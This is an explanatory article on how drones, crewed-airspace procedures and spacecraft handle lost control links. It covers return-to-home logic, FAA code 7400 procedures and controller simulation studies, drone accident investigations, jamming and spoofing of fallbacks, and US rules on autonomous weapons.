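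A drone over water or a motorway needs to go somewhere else, and the best place may be further from home. With a 10 m/s tailwind, the same 480 seconds would take it up to 12 km, so a downwind rally point could save a drone that can't get back.

### When the drone does not know where it is

Return to home also depends on satellite positioning, because the drone has to know both where it is and where home is. If a multicopter running PX4 loses its position on a mission, it returns home if it still has a valid global position and a home point. Otherwise, it lands under control if it can track its movement in some other way, such as with a camera pointed at the ground. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends, and the wind can carry it sideways. A fixed-wing drone with no position estimate circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the signal recovers, before it descends.

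### Two published decision schemes

In *DesCert*, a DARPA project to make safety-critical software easier to certify, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) designed rules for an "advanced fail-safe" module in ArduPilot's multicopter software. Under these rules, a drone that receives no heartbeat signal for three seconds flies to a rally point, loiters there and tries to reconnect. After repeated losses, it returns home for good.

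Three seconds is a short timeout, and it gave about 46 false alarms an hour in the earlier example of a bursty link. But the first response is mild, so a false alarm causes a detour without ending the flight. Because the drone also counts losses, it would soon head home if its link kept recovering and failing, as in that example. That is reasonable, since its controllers could not rely on reaching it.

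The team wrote the requirements in a precise notation, generated tests from them, and checked them with a model checker, a program that searches the states a design can reach for any that break a stated rule. The rules cover lost communication, low battery, lost satellite positioning and crossing a boundary, with an order of priority among them. Such checks can show that the rules are consistent and that the software follows them, but not that three seconds is the right wait or that the rally point is well placed.

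Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, choose the response by what still works. Their example is a 7 kg multicopter that carries defibrillators across a city at a height of about 120 m:

- If an outside service, such as the link, is temporarily unavailable, the drone hovers.
- If communication has failed permanently, or something aboard has failed but the drone can still navigate, it returns to base.
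- If it cannot navigate but can still control its path, it picks a landing place for itself and makes an emergency landing.
- If it can neither continue nor land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

Each response depends on fewer working systems than the one before it. But the drone cannot distinguish a temporary loss from a permanent one, so the designer still has to guess how long it should hover while waiting for the link to return. Counting repeated losses, as in *DesCert*, would give the drone a little more information.

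Emergency landing is the hardest of the four to do well. Guerin and colleagues rate landing on a busy road as the worst outcome, because it could cause a crash with several deaths, and landing on a person as the second worst. A parachute makes hitting a person much less severe but barely changes the danger of landing on a road. They therefore require the landing system to avoid roads at all costs, though some earlier methods treated roads as good landing places because they are flat. Their system labels the parts of a camera image and runs a second check on how reliable the labels are. They present only preliminary, qualitative results, so it is not yet clear how often the system would choose a bad landing site in a real city.

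### Ending the flight on purpose

Flight termination is the last resort in both PX4's ranking and the city scheme. In PX4, termination shuts down normal steering and moves every output to a preset position, which can release a parachute or set a fixed-wing drone up to glide. PX4's "disarm" action stops the motors but does not release a parachute.

If the 7 kg delivery drone fell freely from 120 m, it would hit the ground at about 48 m/s with 8,200 joules of energy. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, report that the French regulator allowed 69 joules. To stay under that limit, the parachute would have to slow the drone to about 4.4 m/s or less. At that speed, the descent would take 27 seconds, and a 10 m/s wind would carry the drone 270 m. The designer has to keep a strip at least that wide free of roads and crowds, or accept that the drone may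 drift into them.

Parachutes also need a minimum height to open, and they can tangle if the drone is tumbling. Afman and colleagues proposed trimming the propellers instead, using a small motor on each arm to push a blade into the spinning propeller. The shortened propellers cannot keep the drone in the air even at full throttle, but they still allow some steering. The team had built only a proof of concept at the time of writing.

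Whether termination is a good fallback depends on what lies around the drone. Afman and colleagues argue that over empty fields, a kill switch can stop a drone from drifting into a nearby schoolyard after its link fails. Over a crowd, they would want the drone to have wings so that it could glide clear. The development version of PX4 lets owners set two boundaries. A drone that crosses the inner one holds position or turns back, and if it still crosses the outer one, it ends its flight. The gap between the two must be at least the drone's stopping distance, which is $v^2/2a$ for a multicopter flying at speed $v$ and braking at $a$. At 15 m/s and a braking rate of 3 m/s², that is 37.5 m, before any allowance for a tailwind.

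### Fly-aways

Drone owners call it a fly-away when a drone heads off and its pilot can't bring it back. A return-to-home function that works as designed can cause one. If the owner takes off before the drone has stored a new home point, the drone may still have the old one. If the link then drops or the battery runs low, it heads for the place where its previous flight began, which could be several US states away, according to Afman and colleagues.

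They also call return to home the most common cause of fly-aways, though they list others, including bad compass data, software faults, lost connections and pilot error, and acknowledge that nobody had statistics on the number of fly-aways. The evidence for this ranking is thin because it comes from a search of online threads. People post when something has gone wrong, they rarely have flight logs, and a drone flying towards last week's take-off point is easier to explain in a post than a software fault.

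The same paper cites a poll, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, of 774 owners of one popular drone. Nearly a third had experienced a fly-away, and 122 of them, or 16% of everyone who answered, never got the drone back. People who had lost a drone may have been more likely to answer, and the poll does not show how many of the fly-aways began with a return to home. A stale home point is still worth guarding against, because the mechanism is clear and the owner only has to wait for the drone to confirm its home point before taking off.

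Afman's laboratory also had a fly-away, which was unrelated to the home point. As a quadcopter was landing with a low battery, it suddenly accelerated upwards and stopped responding to the pilot. It drifted about 90 m up and away before the battery died and it fell into an empty field. The flight controller had recorded a constant throttle input that the pilot never made. A lost-link timeout would probably not have helped, because the autopilot was still registering commands.

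## How do air traffic controllers handle a large drone that nobody is flying?

Small drones mostly fly low, away from other traffic. Large ones, such as the US military's Global Hawk surveillance aircraft, pass through the same airspace as airliners, so air traffic controllers have to keep them apart from other aircraft. When a large drone loses its link, controllers clear a path for it, as they do for a pilot whose radio has failed. The pilot follows a published rule that every controller has learned, but the drone follows a route chosen by its operator, so the controller has to find out what that route is before the drone turns onto it.

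### What the procedure must contain

In the United States, the lost-link procedure is part of the paperwork that allows a large drone to fly, either its special airworthiness certificate or a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization. The FAA's 2016 notice listed minimum contents for the procedure, including the route, orbit points, altitudes, termination points and communications procedures.

For example, a drone that loses its link while flying west at 24,000 ft might continue to a named fix, turn south to a point over empty desert, and circle there for an hour in case the link returns. It would then fly home and land itself. If it could not get home, it would come down on a disused bombing range.

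The notice's definition of a lost-link procedure is stricter than this list because it requires flight termination whenever the link cannot be re-established. Taken literally, that would bring down a drone that could have landed itself at its base, so the definition fits the list only if an automatic landing counts as recovery.

The operator loads the lost-link procedure into the drone's flight computer and ties it to the flight plan, so an ordinary instruction from an air traffic controller can make the procedure unsuitable. Suppose a controller sends the drone 30 nautical miles north to avoid a storm, and the link fails there. If the drone flies straight from there to the start of its lost-link route, it may cross military airspace that the planned path avoided. The remote pilot ought to check for this before accepting the instruction, but this is hard to do quickly.

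### Code 7400 and the steps that follow

A drone's transponder signals a lost link by switching to code 7400, which the FAA reserves for this purpose. The switch has to be automatic, because a pilot whose uplink has failed can no longer control the transponder. If only the downlink has failed, the pilot has to set the code over the uplink or telephone air traffic controllers.

In 2016 some drones could not yet send the new code for a lost link. The FAA warned that the Global Hawk would keep sending 7600, the code for radio failure, and told air traffic controllers to treat that code from a Global Hawk as a lost link. Controllers therefore had to know what type of aircraft was sending 7600, because a pilot whose radio had failed would go to a different place than a Global Hawk that had lost its link.

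In 2017 the FAA moved the notice's instructions into its standing order for air traffic controllers, where they now form paragraph 5-2-6 of the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*. In a later text of that paragraph, the FAA notes that screens show "LLNK" or "LL" beside the aircraft in place of the digits. An air traffic controller who sees the code should:

1. Find the drone's lost-link procedure in its certificate.
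2. Coordinate with others as needed so that the drone can fly the procedure.
3. Tell a supervisor when there is time, so that the event goes on record.
4. Switch to the order's rules for emergencies if the drone departs from its procedure or something else goes wrong.

The remote pilot usually has a telephone and, if the downlink still works, a screen showing the drone's position, so the pilot can tell controllers if the drone leaves its route.

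The FAA also requires lost-link procedures to be available "in their simplest form" at the desks of the air traffic controllers responsible for the drone. The certificate itself has no standard layout, and a controller may struggle to find the lost-link route in it while managing other traffic.

### How much warning is enough?

*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested how quickly air traffic controllers need this information. The study recruited ten working controllers from seven US facilities that handle aircraft between airports. All but one had worked with drones, mostly Global Hawks and Predators. Each controller managed simulated high-altitude traffic around the San Francisco Bay area, without the colleague who often assists. Drones made up 10–20% of the traffic.

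Each participant worked 14 half-hour scenarios. In 12 of them, one drone lost its link and later turned onto a lost-link route. The researchers varied three things:

- **The wait for the route.** The participant learned the route either one minute or four minutes after code 7400 appeared.
- **The time before the turn.** The drone turned either two or four minutes after the participant received the route.
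- **The delivery method.** The remote pilot read the route over the radio, a supervisor handed over a printed copy, or the route appeared on the participant's screen, ready to accept with a click.

In another scenario the drone lost its link but stayed on its flight plan, and in the last, no drone lost its link. The researchers collected workload ratings every three minutes and a questionnaire after each scenario. They also logged when aircraft came too close together and when participants entered the new route into the air traffic computer.

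The computer predicts conflicts from the route it has stored and notifies neighboring sectors of aircraft heading their way. Until somebody enters the new route, it predicts conflicts from the old one.

The delivery method had the largest effect. The table gives average results, with the distance a drone would cover at 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute, before the participant finished entering its route:

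| Delivery | Effectiveness (1–10) | Workload due to the lost link (1–10) | Time to finish entering the route | Distance flown at 300 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot by radio | 5.0 | 5.8 | 228 s | 19 nautical miles |
| Printed copy | 5.6 | 5.4 | 110 s | 9 nautical miles |
| On screen | 8.8 | 3.5 | 63 s | 5 nautical miles |

When the pilot read out the route and the drone turned two minutes later, many participants were still entering the route after the turn. The pilot had to read the route's seven parts over a busy frequency, and the participant had to write them down, read them back and type them in. Because of this work, participants rated these scenarios worse than the others, even though these were the only ones in which they could still talk to the remote pilot. The ratings therefore don't show that air traffic controllers would rather lose contact with the pilot.

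When routes were delivered on screen, one participant never noticed the small marker showing that a new one was available, so he never entered the route. The researchers recommended adding a sound or a blinking light.

### Two minutes and four minutes

Thompson and colleagues suggest giving air traffic controllers the lost-link route within two minutes, and having the drone wait at least four more minutes before it turns. At 300 knots, the drone would fly up to 10 nautical miles before controllers knew its route and at least another 20 before turning.

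Nobody tested the two-minute figure, which lies between the one-minute wait participants preferred and the four-minute wait the researchers concluded was manageable. However, when the pilot delivered the route by radio, participants rated overall safety lower after a one-minute wait (6.9 out of 10) than after a four-minute one (8.5). Some said that one minute left them too little time to prepare after they noticed the code.

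The four-minute figure is based mainly on how long participants took to enter routes, and on their comments. Nearly all finished entering routes within seven minutes, though the slowest took more than ten, and the researchers thought a delay of around seven minutes might give the best chance of being ready. Participants rated their handling of the lost link slightly safer with a four-minute delay than with a two-minute one (9.0 against 8.7), but rated overall safety slightly lower (8.4 against 8.7).

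The simulation could not show that longer warnings prevent collisions. Aircraft came too close together only three times, and the drone with the lost link was never involved. Participants knew the timings in advance, and the lost-link routes included no altitude changes. Some participants also said the traffic was less demanding than in their normal work, so four minutes might not be enough in heavier traffic.

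### Where the drone should turn

The researchers also had to decide what would trigger the turn. If a drone turned a set number of minutes after sending 7400, an air traffic controller would have to work out where it would be at that moment. A 30-second error at 300 knots misplaces the turn by 2.5 nautical miles, and the controller may have to correct the route in the computer several times.

The researchers chose to have the drone turn at a named fix on its existing route. The air traffic controller can enter the new route at once, and the operator can check in advance that it avoids restricted airspace. But a drone that loses its link one nautical mile before the fix will reach it in 12 seconds. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing when each drone lost its link, which is not possible in a real flight.

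A rule could combine the two approaches by having the drone turn at the first fix that is at least six minutes ahead. That would allow two minutes for delivering the route and four for clearing traffic. At 300 knots, the fix would be at least 30 nautical miles away. The drone would need enough fuel for the extra distance, and its operator would have to plan a safe route from every fix where it might turn.

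### Using routes that air traffic controllers already know

Air traffic controllers already use published instrument procedures, which are charted routes for leaving an airport, arriving at it and approaching a runway. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether lost-link routes could be built into these procedures.

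Researchers recruited five pairs of air traffic controllers who handle traffic near airports. Drones lost their links during departure, arrival or cruise in 12 scenarios, and each phase of flight also had a baseline scenario. The remote pilots could still talk to the controllers throughout. The researchers measured how often aircraft came too close to each other, for how long and by how much, along with efficiency, workload and how well the controllers could follow what was happening.

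Participants rated the procedures as effective, and the researchers concluded that modified instrument procedures were a viable way to tell air traffic controllers what a drone would do. The researchers wanted every drone at a given airport to follow the same procedure, but they did not recommend one route for all airports. For example, circling before returning to base may suit one airport, while returning immediately may suit another.

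### The case for and against one standard

If each manufacturer or operator writes its own lost-link procedure, ones that are safe individually can still cause trouble together. Suppose three drones in the same sector lose their links when a shared satellite fails. One climbs and circles, another turns back after two minutes, and the third continues to its destination. The air traffic controller has to look up three procedures and check whether the paths cross.

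The simulation never included more than one lost link at a time, so it gives only a rough idea of the workload when several drones lose their links. With printed copies, participants took an average of 110 seconds to finish entering a route, so an air traffic controller entering three routes one after another would need 330 seconds. If all three drones turned after four minutes, the last would turn 90 seconds before its route was ready. With on-screen delivery, entering all three routes would take 189 seconds.

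A common procedure would make much of this work unnecessary. Air traffic controllers could learn it in training, as they learn the radio-failure rule, and would then know most of what they needed when they saw code 7400. In earlier FAA research, which Thompson and colleagues summarize, controllers said that knowing which procedure a drone would follow mattered more than what the procedure was. They wanted a few known options, such as continuing on the flight plan or diverting to a fixed location.

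The main argument against a single lost-link standard is that drones have different capabilities. The simulated drones in the en route study included a turboprop that cruised at 214 knots and could not fly above 25,000 ft, and a jet that cruised at 330 knots and could reach 28,000 ft. If the standard holding altitude were 27,000 ft, the jet could reach it but the turboprop could not. Some drones can also land themselves at many airports, while others may need equipment at their home base.

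The choice of procedure also depends on the drone's surroundings. Continuing on the flight plan is easiest for air traffic controllers because the drone does what they expect, but the drone may then arrive at a busy airport with nobody able to command it. Returning to base may keep it away from people but take it back through traffic that has closed in behind it.

Regulators could standardize the timing, the type of turning point and the format in which controllers receive the route, and let operators choose from a short list of procedures approved for each area. This would deal with the problems measured in the simulations, which came mostly from slow delivery and data entry, and still leave room for local differences. The list would have to stay short because each extra option is another possibility for the controller to check.

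### The rules in different countries

Britain adopted 7400 as an emergency transponder code on 7 May 2026. The UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026) requires anyone flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight in controlled airspace to brief the affected air traffic units before the flight, including on what the drone will do if it loses its link. If the link is lost, the pilot contacts those units to report its status and to coordinate what the drone will do if control returns.

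British air traffic controllers must treat the drone as an unknown aircraft if it departs from the briefed path or if they know nothing about the flight. American controllers would use their emergency rules for a drone that left its procedure. In both countries, controllers cannot tell from code 7400 alone where the drone is going, so a controller who lacks the procedure has little information to act on.

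Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* explains why the older codes don't suit a drone that has lost its link. Code 7600 implies that a pilot can still see out and steer the aircraft, and 7700 signals a general emergency that may put lives at risk. A drone flying its stored route fits neither description. The article adds that ICAO had not yet officially recognized 7400 and that Europe had no equivalent for drones, since the EU's new code, 7601, covers only crewed aircraft. A drone that lost its link while flying from Britain to France could therefore enter airspace where its code had no agreed meaning.

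ICAO has built part of an international framework. It has standards for the link itself, and Annex 6, Part IV covers international flights by remotely piloted aircraft and the certificates their operators need. Part IV is due to apply from the same day in November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, unless the recommended postponement goes ahead.

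ICAO is still developing a common lost-link procedure. The Civil Aviation Authority expects ICAO's new radio-failure rules to complement the lost-link procedures for drones. Until a common procedure exists, an operator with an international certificate could still need a different lost-link plan for each country on its route.

In the United States, the FAA's proposed Part 108 would create a general framework for flying drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and by law it had 16 months to issue the final rule. The White House's regulatory office began reviewing the rule on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

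The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport and those in the controlled airspace around busier airports. Under such a rule, a lost-link turn could be a problem even where no air traffic controller is involved, because the pilot of a small plane would have to keep clear of a drone without knowing it was about to change course, and the drone's pilot could not stop the turn. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on the right-of-way provisions in January 2026, and that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

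## What have accidents and jamming shown about drone fallbacks?

Military drones routinely lose their links, and most circle until contact returns. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that they "almost always" regain it quickly. Accident investigators see only the exceptions, so their reports show how fallbacks fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

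### A Predator without an engine

On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was watching the Arizona border with a Predator B, a propeller drone, flying at 15,000 ft. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for flying and one for the camera. When the flying console froze, the pilot switched control to the other.

A lever on the camera console normally adjusted the camera's iris, but it controlled the fuel valve when that console was flying the drone. When the console took over, the lever was in the middle position, which shuts off the fuel, and the engine stopped. The pilot should have matched the lever positions before the switch, but he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. An alarm sounded, but every fault had the same tone, and a technician took it for a lost satellite connection. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but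 did not know why.

The two men then deliberately shut down the ground transmitter so that the drone would fly its lost-link procedure while they worked out the problem, according to Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, a copy of the NTSB's database entry. They expected it to climb to 15,000 ft and follow a set course until contact returned, but without an engine it could only glide. An instructor soon came in and spotted the lever, but by then the drone had sunk out of the antenna's line of sight and could not receive a command. It crashed within 100 yards of a house about 15 minutes after its last transmission, and nobody was hurt.

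The Predator had a backup satellite link, but according to the NTSB's factual report, the drone switched it off to save power when the engine stopped and it was running on battery. The automatic ignition needed the satellite system, so it was unavailable too, and the drone could not open its own fuel valve. The drone also switched off its transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer see its altitude just as it fell out of the airspace reserved for it.

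The lost-link procedure had faults that would have mattered even if the engine had kept running. The pilot who set up the mission had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 ft, and nobody raised it when the drone moved to an area that needed a higher one. The reserved airspace ran from 14,000 to 16,000 ft, so a drone with a working engine could have descended out of it. Air traffic controllers expected the drone to return at 15,000 ft, as it had after earlier link losses, but CBP had changed the routes without telling them.

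The drone also could not land by itself. If the link never came back, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere on the loop. The planners had checked the loop for houses only on a website whose satellite pictures were up to three years old. An Air Force Predator had crashed in a similar way in January 2005. The US Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005) reports that the crew rebooted both control stations but never regained the link, and the drone was lost when its fuel ran out.

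In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB asked CBP to plan a safe place for such a crash, to keep essential equipment powered after an engine failure, and to find a way to restart the engine without line of sight.

### A kill switch that nobody could check

A fallback can also depend on a second link that has failed unnoticed. On 4 July 2019 an Australian company flew a 95 kg racing drone in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood, in southern England. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by Britain's air accident investigators, describes a drone that levelled itself and held its last throttle setting if it lost its control signal. It had no satellite positioning and could not return home. The only protection was a kill switch, on a separate radio, that was supposed to stop the motors.

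The drone's pilot lost control just over a minute after take-off. His colleague tried the kill switch, but it didn't work. The drone climbed to about 8,000 ft, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, before its battery died and it fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses.

The kill switch passed its test before the flight, and it worked again afterwards once investigators reattached two parts that had come off. But its radio was one-way, so the crew got no acknowledgement from the drone and could not know the connection was lost until they needed it.

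The wiring also kept the motors running unless a kill command arrived. If the motors had been wired to stop whenever the kill-switch signal disappeared, this flight would have ended early. But with that wiring, a momentary dropout could also bring down the 95 kg drone, possibly on the audience. With a two-way connection and a heartbeat, the crew would have been warned and could have landed while they still had control.

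### The wrong route in memory

Two crews usually share a flight of the Predator B, which the Air Force calls the MQ-9. One crew, near the airfield, handles take-off and landing, and the other, often far away, flies the mission. Each crew loads its own "emergency mission", the route the drone will follow if it loses its link.

An accident report published by the US Department of Defense describes one of these handovers going wrong. Interference blocked the downlink while the airfield crew was controlling the drone. About a minute later the crew cut the uplink, as the emergency procedure required, to make the drone start its emergency mission. The pilot was required to send a new route after the handover, but the attempt failed, so the drone flew the route it had received from the mission crew. That route led away from the airfield, and the drone's downlink transmitters were off.

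The mission crew had not deleted any of the old waypoints before handing over, and the drone did not have enough fuel to visit them all and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. Cutting the uplink would have been sensible if the drone had held the right route. A handover rule could prevent this by keeping the first crew in charge until the drone has sent back the route it holds.

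A stored procedure that works in one phase of flight can also be wrong in another. In September 2020, an MQ-9 was slowing down after landing in Kuwait when another crew tried to launch a different drone on the same frequency. The landing drone lost its uplink and started to turn left. According to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that investigated, the drone then followed its built-in procedure, running its engine towards full power and trying to take off. It left the runway and was catastrophically damaged. Climbing away makes sense for a drone that loses its link in the air, but this one only needed to brake.

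### Commands that arrive at the wrong moment

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes into the flight. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew about 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course* reports that the Navy regained control after about 30 minutes by switching to another ground station.

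The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and published little more. The Register, citing *Aviation Week*, adds that the Fire Scout helicopter seems to have received a command just as it was about to start its lost-link procedure, and then abandoned the procedure. This account is second-hand, but it describes a familiar kind of software fault. If a program treats any command as proof that the link is back, one late message can cancel the return. The program should then restart its timer and return the aircraft if no further message arrives before the timeout, but for some reason the Fire Scout did not do this.

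A stray command can do harm even if the lost-link procedure keeps running. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* describes a drone that drifted left on the runway during take-off while its pilot steered right to correct. The link dropped, and the drone began an automatic take-off. The crew was supposed to block further commands at this point but was slow to do so. The link returned briefly and delivered the pilot's right-rudder command, and the drone swerved towards the edge of the runway. When the link dropped again, the drone tried again to take off but could not recover from the angle.

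The crew of an MQ-1B, a smaller Predator, did not realize that the drone's link had returned. They had not set their ground station's controls for flight, and the drone followed those controls into the ground. Air Combat Command put the loss at $4.2 million and criticized unclear emergency checklists. Under ICAO's rule, a returning signal restores normal operation only after the pilot acts. That rule would probably have saved this drone, because the lost-link procedure would have kept flying it until the crew was ready.

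### Ten days looking for a Shadow

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, launched a Shadow, a 450-pound Army surveillance drone, and lost contact with it soon after it left the catapult. They searched nearby, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably broken up. A hiker found it in a tree near Denver on 9 February.

Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reconstructs the flight from civilian radar data. The drone flew east into New Mexico, turned sharply north, and covered about 400 miles in five hours and ten minutes before radar lost it in the mountains. At that speed it would have needed another three hours to reach the tree, for a total of just over eight hours. The Shadow can fly for nine hours, so it may well have flown until its fuel was nearly gone.

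The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official for uncrewed systems, suggested that this had failed and that the drone kept its last heading. That doesn't fit well with its right-angle turn over New Mexico, unless something changed the heading on the way. The Army had not released a cause when the article appeared, so the case is weak evidence about how the software fails. It is better evidence about the people on the ground, who lost contact, assumed the drone had crashed, and searched the wrong state.

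### Cutting the link on purpose

The Nogales crew cut their own link because they thought they knew what the drone would do next. An opponent who knows what a drone does after losing its link can exploit that by jamming, which drowns the radio signal in noise. Encryption stops an opponent from forging commands, but it doesn't help real commands get through the noise, so a jammer can start the fallback without breaking the encryption.

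Each common fallback gives an opponent something:

| Fallback | What an opponent gains by triggering it |
|---|---|
| Return to home | The mission ends, and the drone may lead the opponent to its crew |
| Loiter | The drone stays in one place and uses up its battery |
| Land | The opponent may be able to collect the drone |
| Carry on | Less, but nobody can correct the drone or call it off |

Military planners can reduce these gains by sending the drone back to a point away from its crew or by varying its route. But air traffic controllers need to know the route in advance. CBP treated the details of its lost-link routes as security-sensitive, and the NTSB left them out of its published findings at CBP's request. CBP also failed to share its revised routes with the controllers who had to clear the way for them. A drone operator can give controllers its routes in confidence, but the two organisations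 have to arrange this deliberately, and CBP and the air traffic facilities had not planned it properly.

### Returning to the wrong place

Interference often blocks satellite positioning along with the link. The drone then loses contact with its controllers and its means of navigating home at the same time, much as the Predator lost both its engine and its backup link.

A drone without satellite positioning can fall back on its compass, airspeed and motion sensors, but these cannot detect a steady wind. Without correction, a 10 m/s crosswind would push it 36 km off course in an hour, enough to take a drone flying near a border into another country.

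A false position is worse than none because nothing prompts the drone to stop using it. Satellite signals are faint at ground level, and a transmitter that imitates them can make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Suppose the drone's true position is $p$, its calculated position is $p+e$, and home is $h$. The drone steers until its calculated position equals $h$, so it stops at $h-e$. If the error is 5 km to the east, the drone will land 5 km west of home, and its software will record that it reached home.

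The software can catch a crude error by comparing the satellite position with readings from the drone's other sensors. For example, a drone that flies at 15 m/s cannot have moved 5 km in a second. But if a false position passes these checks, the software treats it as valid, so the drone will still try to return.

In December 2011, Iran displayed an almost undamaged American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed to have captured it by exploiting its lost-link fallback. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published conclusive evidence.

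In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in southern Estonia. Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone heading for a target in Russia, and that Russian interference had pushed it off course. On the night of 9 September, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, where Polish and allied fighters shot some of them down. Belarus said that drones had strayed because of jamming, but the Polish government denied that it was an accident. Interference explains one stray drone more easily than twenty in one night, although drones with the same receivers flying through the same jamming could stray together.

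A country can't tell from a drone's path whether the drone was sent into its airspace or got lost, and may have to shoot it down either way. According to The Register, a US fighter once shot down an American MQ-9 over Afghanistan that had stopped responding to its crew and following its safety procedures, to keep it from crossing the border.

### What may an armed drone do without its link?

An armed drone also needs a rule about its weapons. In the United States that rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected.

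The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not pick and attack targets that nobody had already selected. The 2023 edition does not state this requirement. It mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", alongside jamming, false signals and software errors, and it requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

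Much of the old rule survives indirectly. A drone with a mode for choosing its own targets after losing its link no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous, and most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The designer of an ordinary armed drone therefore still cannot add that mode without review. But the Pentagon can now approve it through the same process as any other autonomous weapon, with no separate rule about the link.

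The directive also requires weapons to finish an attack within time and area limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so if it has lost its link, it must end the attack. But the clause doesn't require a weapon that is still within its limits to stop just because the link has failed.

Suppose an operator selects a radar vehicle as a target, allows the drone to attack it until 14:00, and loses the link at 13:40. The drone is still allowed to attack at 13:50. If an ambulance parks beside the vehicle at 13:45, the operator can't call off the attack without a working link. The time limit restricts how old the decision to attack can get, but the scene can still change before the limit expires. A shorter limit would lower that risk only by ruling out more attacks.

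Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, including those that strike equipment, under an operator's supervision, to defend bases, ships or drones from attack. The directive's definition requires that the operator be able to stop such a weapon, even after a failure. "Failure" includes degraded communications, so a weapon that can be stopped only over one radio link seems to fall short of the definition when that link is jammed. The directive doesn't explain how designers should solve this.

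The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and conduct its reviews openly. It also points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

### Weapons that finish the attack alone

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want weapons that don't need a radio link. If a drone goes home whenever it loses contact, a jammer beside the target is enough to stop it. In Ukraine, both sides have turned to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and to software that keeps a drone on a target its pilot marked while the link still worked.

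The American directive treats that kind of software as semi-autonomous, like "fire and forget" missiles, if the operator chose the particular target. A drone that flies into an area, loses its link and then looks for any tank would need the senior review, because choosing a general class such as "tanks" does not count as selecting a target.

War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important as American forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It stresses that the directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, and it holds that people exercise their judgment when they authorize force before launch. Human Rights Watch wants national law and an international treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

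The accidents somewhat support the case for caution. Even in peacetime, crews left an old altitude in a Predator's settings and an old route in an MQ-9's memory. Those fallbacks were meant only to bring a drone home or keep it circling. An armed drone that continues its attack after losing its link could follow an out-of-date instruction and kill people nobody meant to target before the link returned. Designers can lower the risk by restricting the attack to a short time, a small area and individually chosen targets, but each of these limits also makes the weapon less useful against an enemy who moves and jams.

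## What does a spacecraft do in safe mode?

When a spacecraft coasting between planets falls back to safe mode, it stops work and waits. It can usually wait for days because it needs no engine to stay up and draws power from sunlight or a nuclear source, whereas a drone that has lost its link uses up battery or fuel while it waits. According to Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, the spacecraft must hold an orientation that keeps its temperature stable, lets it generate more power than it uses, and allows it to receive commands.

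A spacecraft usually enters safe mode because something aboard has gone wrong, and its link to Earth may still be working. Over long distances, however, signals take too long for controllers to respond to an emergency in time. Signals from Cassini, the NASA probe that orbited Saturn until 2017, took well over an hour to reach Earth, and replies took just as long. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a valve that fails to close after a tank is pressurized. On Cassini, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth.

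### How a fault monitor works

Morgan worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's deep-space missions. JPL engineers use the term "fault protection" for the backup hardware and onboard software that deal with such failures. The software consists of monitors and responses. A monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a fixed threshold and counts how many readings in a row fall on the wrong side of it. When the count reaches a preset number, the monitor triggers a response, which is a stored list of commands.

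Engineers call this count a persistence filter, and its length involves the same trade-off as the timeout on a link.

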